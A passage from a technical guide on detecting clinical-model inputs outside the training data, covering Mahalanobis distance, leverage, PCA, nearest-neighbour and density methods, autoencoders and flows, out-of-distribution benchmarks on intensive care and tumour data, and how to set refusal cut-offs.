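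Chemists often use leverage, a close relative of this distance. For a patient's row of values $x$, with a 1 in front for the intercept, and the matrix $X$ of all the training rows,

$$h=x\,(X^{T}X)^{-1}x^{T}=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{D^2}{n-1}.$$

With one predictor, $\sqrt{h}$ is the square-root term in the standard-error formula for a straight line. Leverage extends this term to several predictors. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, give the usual warning limit as three times the average leverage. *2D-QSAR-guided design of potent carbamate-based inhibitors of acetylcholinesterase* writes this limit as $3(K+1)/n$ for $K$ predictors. With two predictors and 10,000 patients, the limit is 0.0009. The patient at (2, −2) exceeds it with a leverage of 0.0041, while the patient at (2, 2) has a leverage of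 0.0005.

This limit is equivalent to a squared distance of about $3K+2$, or 8 here. Like a percentile limit, it doesn't change with the number of patients. Leverage also assumes a linear regression model, so it is poorly suited to a forest or a neural network.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the predictors with uncorrelated combinations of them. For standardised sodium and chloride, the first component is their sum divided by √2 and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is their difference divided by √2 and accounts for the other 10%. The patient at (2, −2) scores zero on the first component and 6.3 standard deviations on the second. Squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared component scores, each measured in its own standard deviations, so for this patient it is 40.

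Developers can then set limits on each component. Sahigara and colleagues describe using the minimum and maximum, and *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* used, as one option, three standard deviations either side of the mean. But analysts usually keep only the components with the most variance. If they kept just the first one here, the patient at (2, −2) would look average. Developers should therefore also measure the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the patient's original values and those rebuilt from the kept components. It is 8 for (2, −2) and zero for (2, 2).

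*Assessing Model Applicability* recommends PCA distance over Mahalanobis distance when predictors are numerous or strongly correlated. One reason is that Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is not always possible. The matrix has no inverse if the model includes sodium, chloride, bicarbonate and the anion gap, because the anion gap is sodium minus the other two. It also has no inverse when there are more predictors than patients. Lu and Ishwaran had to leave Mahalanobis distance out of their tests on gene data for that reason.

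All these measures assume that the data cluster around one centre. If half the training patients are on dialysis, the mean creatinine falls in the gap between the dialysis patients and the rest, so a patient in that gap gets one of the lowest scores.

### Distance from the nearest patients

The $k$-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method handles gaps better because it doesn't measure distance from a centre. The software calculates the distance from the new patient to every training patient, and the novelty score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest, or sometimes the average distance to the nearest $k$. A patient with a creatinine of 4.5 mg/dL scores high because the nearest training values are around 3 and 6, while most patients at the hospital have thousands of neighbours within a fraction of a mg/dL.

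This reverses the count rule by fixing the number of patients and measuring how wide the window must be to include them. The two rules agree when $k$ = 139 and the cut-off is the widest difference over which clinicians expect similar risk. Lu and Ishwaran use 20 neighbours in their comparison, a common number for detecting outliers but too few to estimate a risk.

One cut-off for the whole dataset can be too strict where patients are spread out and too loose where they are crowded together. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, give each training sample its own threshold to follow the local density. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead divides by the local density. It starts from the reachability distance from $x$ to a neighbour $z$, which is the ordinary distance or $z$'s own distance to its $k$-th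 neighbour, whichever is larger. The local density at $x$ is one over the average reachability distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(x)$:

$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{density}(z)}{\text{density}(x)}.$$

Suppose a new patient is 0.5 units from the nearest training patients. If those training patients are 0.1 units from their own neighbours, the local outlier factor (LOF) is about 5. If they are also 0.5 units from their neighbours, the LOF is about 1, which counts as normal. This is sensible for finding odd records, but an input check should also detect regions with few training patients. A patient in a sparse group of 30 can have a normal LOF, so developers who use LOF should also require a minimum number of training patients nearby.

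Distance scores are also less reliable when a model moves to a new hospital. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, found this kind of problem with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from a table of labelled examples without further training. Distance scores tend to flag ordinary cases from any group absent from the table, such as a new seller on a shopping site. Their method removes one set of groups at a time and scores its members against the rest, which shows how far ordinary members of a new group usually are from the known groups. A developer with records from several hospitals could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time.

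### Drawing a boundary

A density tree divides the input space into boxes and scores each box by the number of training patients it holds relative to its size. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, designed one for robots and other machines controlled by software. They train a decision tree to separate the real data points from imaginary ones spread evenly through the space. The computer doesn't have to generate the imaginary points, because the number in each box can be calculated from the lengths of its sides.

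Suppose 9,000 patients have a creatinine between 0.5 and 3 mg/dL and 1,000 dialysis patients have one between 6 and 14. The tree starts with 10,000 imaginary points spread evenly from 0.5 to 14. A cut at 3 puts 9,000 patients and 1,852 imaginary points on the left, and 1,000 patients and 8,148 imaginary points on the right. This lowers the Gini index, which measures how mixed the two kinds of point are, from 0.50 to 0.24. A second cut at 6 isolates the empty gap between 3 and 6. The tree stops dividing a box when several cuts in a row barely reduce the index, which suggests that the patients in it are spread evenly.

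Each finished box $R$ then gets a score, where a low value means poor coverage:

$$S(R)=\sum_{j} f_j\,\frac{n_R}{n_R+\ell_j E}.$$

Here $n_R$ is the number of training patients in the box, $\ell_j$ is the share of predictor $j$'s range that the box spans, and $f_j$ is that predictor's importance. Gu and Easwaran set $E$ to the number of training patients divided by the number of predictors. In the creatinine example, the ordinary inpatients' box scores 0.83, the dialysis box 0.14 and the gap zero. The dialysis box holds 1,000 patients but scores low because it is wide.

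Clinicians can read the boxes without knowing statistics, for example as "no patients with a creatinine between 3 and 6". But the boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so it takes many of them to describe a diagonal band, such as sodium plotted against chloride. The tree also covers only the space between each predictor's minimum and maximum, so the separate limits on each predictor are still needed.

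*QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* describes a classifier that tests combinations more directly. It is trained to tell real training records from records made by shuffling each predictor separately. Shuffling preserves each predictor's distribution but breaks the links between predictors. In the sodium example, about 37 of 10,000 shuffled records would be within half a standard deviation of (2, −2) on both tests, and essentially no real ones would be, so the classifier would learn to reject that combination. Outside the range of the data, it has no records of either kind to learn from.

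A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary from the training patients alone. With the usual kernel, a formula for similarity, it accepts a patient if

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\exp\!\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\right)-\rho\;\ge\;0.$$

The method places bumps of height $\alpha_i$ on the training patients at or beyond the boundary, adds them up and accepts any patient for whom the total is at least $\rho$. The developer chooses $\nu$, which caps the share of training patients left outside the boundary, and $\gamma$, which controls the width of the bumps. If $\nu$ is 0.01, at most 100 of the 10,000 training patients are outside. A large $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrow, so the boundary can shrink around individual patients, while a small $\gamma$ makes them wide enough to cover real gaps in the data.

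Schweidtmann and colleagues use this classifier when their test finds holes or separate clusters. They note that it needs less data than estimating the whole density, but that $\gamma$ is difficult to choose automatically. The boundary doesn't show how many patients are near a given point inside it.

### Autoencoders and normalizing flows

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a patient's values into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. With $K$ predictors, the novelty score is the reconstruction error

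$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstructed value. The method assumes that a network trained on ordinary patients will reconstruct unusual ones badly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this assumption can fail. They prove that for PCA and linear networks, some points arbitrarily far from all the data have zero reconstruction error. In the sodium example with one component, (20, 20) is such a point, even though it represents a sodium of 200 mmol/L. In their experiments on two synthetic predictors, ReLU networks also reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly, and sometimes points between two clusters. Smoother activation functions reduced the first problem but not the second.

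Separate limits on each predictor would catch the sodium of 200 but not a point between clusters. In the image experiments, the failures depended on the network's random starting values and sometimes vanished from one round of training to the next. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for points that lie outside the training data but have a low reconstruction error before relying on an autoencoder.

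A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation $z=g(x)$ that turns the training data into a standard normal cloud. The density at a patient's values is then

$$p(x)=p_Z(g(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|,$$

which is the density of the cloud at $z$ multiplied by the factor by which $g$ stretches space at $x$. A low density means a high novelty score. If $g$ is linear, the scores rank patients exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. A curved $g$ can follow curved or skewed data, but far from the training patients nothing constrains its shape.

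High density also doesn't guarantee that a patient is typical. With 100 uncorrelated standardised predictors, most patients have a squared distance from the mean of roughly 100, give or take 14. Someone exactly average on all 100 would have a distance of zero and the highest density, but no real patient is like that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) cites *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson.

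### Scaling, categories and missing values

Some of these methods depend on the units of the predictors. If age is in years and creatinine in mg/dL, kNN treats a difference of one year as equal to a difference of 1 mg/dL, although the creatinine difference matters far more clinically. Dividing each predictor by its standard deviation fixes this, unless a few extreme values have inflated the standard deviation. Lu and Ishwaran's version of kNN therefore subtracts the median and divides by the median absolute deviation, which extreme values barely affect. LOF, one-class classifiers, PCA and autoencoders also need scaled predictors. The convex hull, leverage and Mahalanobis distance give the same answer in any units.

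This check is harder to apply to categorical predictors. Suppose 5% of the training patients have a certain diagnosis, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is unrelated to the other predictors. Having the diagnosis adds 0.95/0.05, or 19, to a patient's squared Mahalanobis distance. With two predictors the limit is 13.8, so the check would reject everyone with the diagnosis, even though 500 training patients have it.

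King and Zeng use a version of Gower's distance, which accepts both numbers and categories:

$$G^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{|x_j-z_j|}{r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the range of predictor $j$ in the training data. Take two patients of the same sex aged 50 and 60, in data that span 80 years of age, where only one of them has diabetes. Their distance is (10/80 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.375. King and Zeng then report the share of the training data that is closer to the new point than roughly the average distance between pairs of records. For Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, that share was about a quarter, and for Saudi Arabia as one in 1996 it was practically zero.

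Gower's distance is also biased, because it counts a difference in diabetes status as much as an 80-year difference in age. For a category that changes the illness completely, such as dialysis, comparing a patient only with training patients in the same category is safer.

Most of these formulas need a complete set of values. According to one statistics package's help page, *Mahalanobis Distance*, a record with any missing value gets a missing distance. Filling the gap with an average can make the check wrongly reject a record or wrongly pass it. A patient with a sodium 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and no chloride result would get a squared distance of 17.4 if the software fills in the average chloride, and the check would reject them for a combination that nobody measured. A patient with every test missing would get a distance of zero and pass as typical.

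When some predictors are missing, it is better to calculate the Mahalanobis distance from only the measured ones, using the matching part of the covariance matrix and a limit for that number of predictors. For example, if only sodium is measured and it is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, the squared distance is 6.25, which is below the 99.9% limit of 10.8. The software should check the number of missing values separately.

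### Irrelevant predictors

Each extra predictor adds ordinary variation to the distance, and with enough predictors that variation hides an abnormal combination. Suppose the patient at (2, −2) also has unremarkable, uncorrelated results for many other tests. Each test adds about 1 to the squared distance on average but raises the limit by more than 1, so the patient eventually falls within the limit.

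| Predictors | Typical squared distance of the (2, −2) patient | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 48 | 29.6 |
| 50 | 88 | 86.7 |
| 100 | 138 | 149.4 |

With 50 predictors the patient is close to the limit, and with 100 the check usually accepts them. If the extra predictors hardly affect the model's output, including them weakens the check without any benefit. They can also cause false alarms, since an unusual value of an irrelevant predictor raises the score as much as an unusual value of an important one.

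Lu and Ishwaran (2026) use the relation between predictors and outcome to decide which differences count. Their method first fits a random forest to the training data. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "creatinine above 2.0 and age over 70". It then removes one condition from a rule, which lets in more training patients, and checks whether their outcomes differ from those of the original group. A predictor gets a high weight if removing its condition often lets in patients with different outcomes. Predictors whose conditions have little effect when removed drop out of the score.

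The same rules then select the training patients for comparison. For a new patient, the software finds every rule that the patient satisfies, removes the condition on one selected predictor at a time and counts how often each training patient falls into the widened regions. If training patient $i$ appears $n_i$ times in total, and a share $p_s$ of those appearances comes from removing predictor $s$, the proximity is

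$$W_i=n_i\sum_s p_s(1-p_s).$$

The proximity measure favours training patients who appear often and for many different predictors. In Lu and Ishwaran's illustration, two training patients are at the same straight-line distance from the new patient. One appears in all three widened regions and gets a proximity of 3 × 2/3 = 2. The other appears in only two and gets 2 × 1/2 = 1.

By default, the comparison group is the tenth of the training patients with the highest proximity, up to 5,000 people. The novelty score is the average distance to these $M$ patients, and one version of it is

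$$d(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{z}\sum_s w_s\,|x_s-z_s|,$$

with standardised values and weights $w_s$ that add up to 1. In Lu and Ishwaran's tests, detection got worse when they dropped the weights or put the unselected predictors back.

The weights come from the training data, so a predictor that never varies there can't receive any weight. If no training patient was on dialysis, for example, the score ignores a yes/no predictor for dialysis, even in the first dialysis patient, for whom it may matter most. Rejecting categories that had no training patients solves this problem. The forest may also rely on different predictors from the hospital's own model, in which case the weights reflect which predictors matter to the forest, not to the hospital's model.

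### Matching the method to the number of predictors

For two or three predictors, developers can plot the training patients and count those within a clinically meaningful distance of each new patient. Clinicians can check the result by eye, and more complex methods are unlikely to do better. The convex hull is a reasonable extra check for up to about 10 predictors if the data have no large holes.

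For models with about four to 20 numerical predictors, Mahalanobis distance with a percentile limit is a good start. It is easy to calculate and explain, but it can miss inputs that fall in gaps between clusters, so developers should add a kNN distance to catch them. If many predictors are categorical, Gower's distance is the better choice.

With more than about 20 predictors, it helps to select or weight them by importance first, either with Lu and Ishwaran's method or by running kNN on the predictors that the model relies on most. PCA suits long lists of strongly correlated measurements, if developers also check the reconstruction error. When predictors outnumber patients, developers have to use some reduction of this kind, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance can't be computed and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless". Autoencoders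 and flows need large datasets and careful testing, and few models that use ordinary clinical measurements have enough predictors to justify them.

Developers should also test any of these checks on a few invented patients before using it. A test patient at (2, −2) would have exposed the error in the tutorial's code, and one with a creatinine of 4.5 shows whether the method can detect a gap in the training data.

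## How well automatic detectors recognise unfamiliar patients

Testing a detector on a few invented patients can show whether it works at all, but not how often it will miss real unfamiliar patients. To estimate this, developers remove a group, such as everyone on dialysis, from the training data and build the detector from the remaining patients. They then compare the removed group's novelty scores with those of ordinary patients held back from training. If the detector works, the removed group gets higher scores.

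The usual summary is again an AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the removed group scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary patient. Below 50%, the detector is worse than guessing, because it tends to rate unfamiliar patients as more typical than familiar ones.

Patients who differ markedly from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and researchers divide them into near and far groups. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) calls a group near if it comes from splitting one dataset, for instance by age or sex, and far if it comes from a different dataset. These labels are based on how the groups were built, not on measured distance, so a far group can still include many patients who resemble the training patients.

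Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, advise developers to test with groups that the hospital could really meet, and they describe three families:

- patients who fail a fixed entry criterion, such as an age limit
- patients who fail a criterion that can change during their stay, such as not being on a ventilator
- patients with a disease that is new or rare in the training data

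If the original study excluded such patients, their records are ready to use, and one detector can score every group. Otherwise developers have to build a new detector for each group, withholding that group from the training data. Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend checking the scores of patients with the rarer outcome. If few training patients died, the detector may flag dying patients as unfamiliar, even though the model is meant to find them.

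### Early tests in intensive care

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's own uncertainty could serve as the novelty score. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from two American databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays at one Boston hospital) and eICU (38,072 stays at many hospitals). For each of 14 routine measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose, they calculated six statistics over seven time windows, which gave 588 predictors.

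They then multiplied one predictor at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more confident as the value became more extreme, consistent with the theorem by Hein and colleagues, so the detection AUROC fell far below 50%. Averaging several networks didn't solve the problem, because networks trained on the same data tend to be overconfident on the same inputs. Two of the uncertainty-based models resisted the effect, but one of them predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of only 61% to 63%. An autoencoder and a form of PCA, which use only the predictors and not the outcome, also detected the corrupted values.

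Real patient groups were harder to recognise as unfamiliar. Ulmer and colleagues removed groups defined by sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis from the training data, and newborns were the only group that the models then recognised as unfamiliar. The autoencoder and PCA also failed on the other groups, though less badly than the uncertainty measures.

The Amsterdam study by Zadorozhny and colleagues left out model confidence for this reason and compared six methods that learn from the predictors alone. Its prediction model estimates whether a patient leaving intensive care will die or be readmitted within seven days, so the training patients are all on their last day in the unit. Patients further from discharge should therefore look less familiar, and they did with five of the six methods. A normalizing flow almost perfectly separated patients four to five days before discharge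 from last-day patients.

No predictor recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator or a kidney-filtering machine, so the detectors could identify these patients only from other values. Most detectors gave them higher scores than ordinary patients, and the two groups' scores overlapped least with the flow. For patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, the flow reached an AUROC of 97% to 98%. For COVID-19 patients, the AUROC was above 70% for the autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and PCA, and above 90% for the flow.

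These results look much better than those of Ulmer and colleagues, but the groups were easier to detect. A patient on a ventilator is much sicker than one about to leave the unit, and the difference affects many measurements at once. The 130 COVID-19 patients came from the same unit but from a separate data collection, so the flow may partly have detected a change in record-keeping or treatment. It flagged 140 patients with only suspected COVID-19 about as well, which fits that explanation, although they may have had similar symptoms.

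### The benchmark on two databases

The benchmark that Azizmalayeri and colleagues published in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025 is much broader. It covers 54,826 eICU patients and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and tests 58 detectors. Seven of them learn the distribution of the predictors. The other 51 combine 17 scoring methods with three kinds of network trained to predict death (a plain network, a ResNet and a transformer). Each method calculates its score from the network's output or its internal values.

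In the far test, each database was used in turn as the unfamiliar one. In the near tests, the familiar patients were white patients in eICU, patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit in MIMIC-IV, or patients over 70 in either database. The table gives the AUROC (%) for some of the detectors.

| Detector | eICU familiar, MIMIC-IV unfamiliar | MIMIC-IV familiar, eICU unfamiliar | Ethnicity (eICU) | Care unit (MIMIC-IV) | Age (eICU) | Age (MIMIC-IV) |
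|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5 | 99.8 | 55.1 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Local outlier factor | 96.5 | 99.2 | 56.0 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 55.3 |
| Normalizing flow | 100.0 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 31.8 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the ResNet | 96.9 | 99.7 | 58.4 | 74.0 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Confidence of the plain network | 51.2 | 13.4 | 47.1 | 66.0 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Confidence of the transformer | 74.3 | 66.1 | 48.4 | 77.6 | 48.1 | 53.4 |

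Several methods told the two databases apart almost perfectly, but none did much better than guessing on age, where the best result was 57.0%, from a variational autoencoder on MIMIC-IV. The flow, which did best in Amsterdam, scored 100% in one far test and 31.8% on care units. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector chosen from a published ranking will work on their own data.

The plain network's 13.4% means an unfamiliar patient had about an 87% chance of getting a more confident prediction than a familiar one. Transformers were less prone to this, and all 17 methods did better than guessing when applied to them in the far tests. But in a toy example with two predictors, the transformer's confidence still rose in some directions away from the data. Scores based on distance mostly did better than confidence on all three networks, so a trained classifier can help detect unfamiliar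 patients if developers measure distances between its internal values.

The near-perfect scores between databases are less impressive than they look. Ulmer and colleagues plotted the older versions of these databases together and found almost no overlap. One of the six statistics for each measurement is the number of times staff recorded it, so a detector could separate the databases partly by charting habits, even if the patients were equally ill.

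The near-chance scores for age show that the other predictors contain little information about whether a patient is younger than 70. If the software can read a patient's age, a lower limit of 70 rejects every younger patient without a detector. Developers need a detector only for groups that they can't define from a recorded value.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested only intensive care data, which are unusually detailed, and warn that the results may not apply to other kinds of records. They also removed patients with missing values in the chosen predictors, so the benchmark doesn't show how the detectors handle incomplete records.

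### Multiplying one value by 10, 100 or 1,000

The benchmark repeats the test in which one predictor is multiplied by a fixed factor. This imitates a unit error, such as the 88.4-fold one for creatinine. For each factor, Azizmalayeri and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random choices of predictor. On eICU, the detection AUROCs (%) were:

| Detector | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
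| Local outlier factor | 84.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the ResNet | 74.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| Confidence of the plain network | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Confidence of the transformer | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |

On MIMIC-IV the local outlier factor was also the best method at every factor, with 78.4%, 84.7% and 86.9%.

The best detectors level off at about 90% even when a value is a thousand times too large. One likely reason for this odd result is that multiplying zero by 1,000 still gives zero, so some of the "corrupted" records may hardly have changed. The test is also harder than detecting a real unit error in one respect, because it alters only one predictor. If a laboratory reports every result in the wrong unit, the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation change in all seven time windows, which alters 28 predictors at once.

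For many predictors, plain limits do better than any of these detectors. If the lower limit is above zero and the upper limit is less than ten times the lower one, multiplying any accepted value by 10 takes it out of range. The creatinine range of 0.5 to 2.6 mg/dL meets this condition, as would any sensible range for sodium, heart rate or body temperature, so their limits catch every tenfold error.

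Limits catch fewer errors in predictors that vary widely. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, can be below 1 mg/L in a healthy person and above 300 in a severe infection, so a 5 entered as 50 looks ordinary. The benchmark also has no factor below 10, so it doesn't test for pounds mistaken for kilograms, a factor of 2.2. A weight of 70 kg would become 154, which is unusual but possible, and the error might show up only in a comparison with other values, such as height.

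### Why small differences are hard to detect

Ulmer and colleagues compared averages to check that their patient groups differed from the rest of the training data, and in many groups a large share of the predictors differed significantly. The detectors still failed, because they have to assess each patient individually, whereas a significance test uses data from the whole group.

Suppose a predictor is normally distributed and a new group has the same spread as the training patients, but a mean that is $\delta$ standard deviations higher. The chance that a random member of the group has a higher value than a random training patient is $p=\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A detector that scores patients by their distance from the training mean, in either direction, then has

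$$\text{AUROC}=p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

With 8,000 training patients and 2,000 in the new group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is eight times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. But $p$ is 0.556 and the AUROC is 50.6%. The AUROC rises to 64% for a difference of one standard deviation, 86% for two and 97% for three. Combining many predictors with small differences raises the AUROC slowly. If 100 uncorrelated predictors all differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the squared distance from the mean has an AUROC of about 58%.

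Missing such a group may not matter. If its members have the same values as many training patients, the training data cover them by definition, and there may be no reason to refuse a prediction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may explain their poor near-group results, but point out that it can't explain the missed tenfold errors, which should be clearly different from the original data.

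Ulmer and colleagues found that their detectors were barely better than guessing at recognising emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. Missing this group could cause harm, because the mortality models did clearly worse on these patients, with AUROCs of 71% to 74% compared with about 84% overall. If a hospital trained a model without emergency patients and then used it on them, its predictions would be confident but poor. Emergency patients may be harder for any model to predict, which could explain part of the drop in AUROC.

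Detectors can also flag patients for whom the model predicts well. When Ulmer and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell eICU from MIMIC-III, the autoencoder and PCA did best, while the uncertainty measures were unreliable. Yet mortality models trained on one database predicted well on the other, so a hospital that withheld predictions for every patient flagged by the autoencoder or PCA would have lost useful ones. A detection AUROC therefore measures how different a group looks, not whether the model fails on it. The two are often related, though. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) reports worse predictions for OOD patients in both of the clinical applications studied, comparing intensive care units and predicting falls.

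### Tests with artificial records

Researchers often create unfamiliar records by shifting the values of real ones, but a shifted record can still be ordinary. In an example from Lu and Ishwaran with 20 independent predictors spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 73% of records stay inside the original range after two predictors are shifted by half a standard deviation. Counting all the shifted records as unfamiliar would penalise a detector for accepting valid inputs, so Lu and Ishwaran counted only those that left the range. In that test, one version of their forest-based method, which compares patients only on the predictors that matter for the outcome, had the best average rank at every size of shift.

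They also altered records from 61 regression datasets in three ways. Older methods, such as the one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor, did best when they distorted the tails of individual predictors within the observed range. The forest-based method did best when they disturbed the relations between predictors and when they pushed values beyond the observed range. Its success with disturbed relations is more useful to a hospital, because limits on each predictor can already catch many out-of-range values. The method also did best on disturbed relations in five gene-activity datasets, with 78 to 240 patients and 475 to 881 genes each, but the results for out-of-range values there were mixed.

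However, the design of these tests favours the forest-based method. Lu and Ishwaran altered only the 10% of predictors that were most useful for predicting the outcome, and their method concentrates on such predictors. This is sensible if changes in other predictors are harmless, but a new kind of patient may differ in ways that did not appear to affect outcomes in the training data.

### Models that predict from a supplied table

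Tabular foundation models make it less obvious which records count as training data, because their makers pretrain them on other tables, often synthetic ones. Developers have to judge coverage against the table of labelled patients that the hospital supplies with each request. If that table contains 500 local patients, none over 80, a 90-year-old is not covered, however much data the maker used for pretraining. If the hospital replaces the table, it has to recalculate the limits and the novelty scores.

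Researchers are already trying tabular foundation models on medical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* compares one of them, TabPFN, with twelve established models on twelve clinical tasks. But the robustness of tabular foundation models to unfamiliar data is underexplored, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests nine of them.

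Wu and colleagues show that the usual way of testing detectors overstates their performance on records from new sources. It splits records at random, so the same sources, such as sellers or users, appear in both the supplied table and the test. When they took the ordinary test records from new sources instead, the AUROCs of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points. On a table of gesture recordings, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for known gestures from familiar sources, 51% for known gestures from new sources, and 76% for a type of gesture missing from the table. A rule that rejected low-confidence records would therefore have rejected the wrong ones.

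Wu and colleagues treat it as a false alarm when a detector flags an ordinary record just because its source is new. By that standard, a detector that perfectly separates eICU from MIMIC-IV would be a poor choice for a hospital that wants to use its model at a second site. Their method, which learns how ordinary records from a new source usually score, beat 16 existing detectors on 14 tables. Its AUROC was 7.4 points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour method tuned to tolerate new sources.

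*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by looking for shifts that harm predictions. It sorts the shifts in 14 datasets, including one on heart disease and one on readmission of diabetes patients, by how much they reduce accuracy, from catastrophic to benign. It then compares a new detector with 15 existing ones. This approach comes closer to what a hospital needs to know than testing whether patients look different.

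### Tumour classifiers with thousands of predictors

DNA methylation classifiers have far more predictors than any of the models above. They identify a tumour's type from chemical marks on its DNA, which a laboratory chip measures at hundreds of thousands of sites. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 832 sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue) and another on 2,204 brain tumours. Each network compressed a tumour's measurements into a few hundred numbers, which the detectors used as input.

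In the main tests, Alom and colleagues used brain tumours as the unfamiliar group for the sarcoma network, and sarcomas for the brain tumour network. They counted the six tumour types that occur in both datasets as familiar. The best method finds one typical direction for each tumour type and flags a sample that aligns with none of them. It reached an AUROC of 97.6% for the sarcoma network and 95.7% for the brain tumour network. A simple nearest-neighbour distance was nearly as good, at 97.4% and 95.1%, while plain Mahalanobis distance reached only 91.0% and 84.3%.

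Detection was worse with all 408,000 sites than with a selected 50,000. For the sarcoma network, the best method's AUROC fell from about 97.5% to 94.6%. Alom and colleagues attribute this to noisy, uninformative sites. Irrelevant predictors cause the same problem for distance scores in smaller models.

These are far groups, so high scores are expected. A smaller test is more convincing because it uses real failures. Alom and colleagues collected 33 clinical samples of tumours that were absent from the training data and that a classifier in clinical use had labelled wrongly. The classifier's confidence was above 90% for 14 of them. The detector separated these 33 samples from familiar sarcomas with an AUROC of 97.3% for the 27 measured on one version of the chip and 98.0% for the six measured on a newer version. Six samples are too few to show that it works equally well on the newer chip,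 but the test shows that a detector can flag errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

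## Choosing the cut-off and counting the patients refused

Limits that exclude few patients on any one predictor can still produce a high refusal rate when a model has many predictors. The software refuses a patient when it withholds a prediction because an input failed a check. Suppose developers accept values from the 1st to the 99th percentile of every predictor, so that each check rejects 2% of patients like those in the training data. If the predictors are independent, a patient passes all $K$ checks with probability $0.98^K$. The software then refuses 18% of these patients with 10 predictors and 33% with 20.

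Developers can also work backwards from the refusal rate they are willing to accept. If the software is to refuse a share $R$ of patients overall, each of $K$ independent predictors may exclude a share

$$1-(1-R)^{1/K}.$$

With 10 predictors, an overall rate of 5% corresponds to 0.51% per predictor, which puts the limits at about the 0.26th and 99.74th percentiles. For a normally distributed predictor, these limits are 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.3 for the 1st and 99th percentiles. Limits this far out are hard to estimate from a small dataset. With 10,000 training patients, about 26 lie beyond each limit. With 1,000, only two or three do, so a single unusual patient can move the limit noticeably.

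### Correlated predictors

Correlation between predictors lowers the refusal rate, because the same patients tend to fail several checks. The table gives the rates for normally distributed predictors with limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

| Correlation between every pair of predictors | Refused with 10 predictors | Refused with 20 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 21% |
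| 0.8 | 8% | 11% |

If 2% of patients fail the check on each of 10 predictors, the share of patients refused is between 2% and 20%, however the predictors are correlated. It is 2% if the same patients fail every check, and 20% if no patient fails more than one.

Correlation also changes which patients are refused. Patients fail an average of 0.2 of the 10 checks in every row, so when fewer patients are refused, each refused patient fails more checks on average. That average is 1.1 with independent predictors, where the usual cause is one odd value, and 2.5 with a correlation of 0.8. Patients with several abnormal results at once are often very ill, so correlation lowers the refusal rate but makes the sickest patients a larger share of those refused.

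Real predictors are correlated to varying degrees, so counting is easier than using a formula. For each training patient and each predictor, the developer calculates the share of patients with a more extreme value on the same side, then keeps each patient's smallest share. The developer finds the 5th percentile of these smallest shares and uses that value as the percentile for every lower limit, and 100 minus that percentile for every upper limit. The software then refuses 5% of the training patients, however the predictors are related. With 10 predictors and a correlation of 0.8, the limits are at about the 0.6th and 99.4th percentiles, noticeably tighter than the formula for independent predictors suggests.

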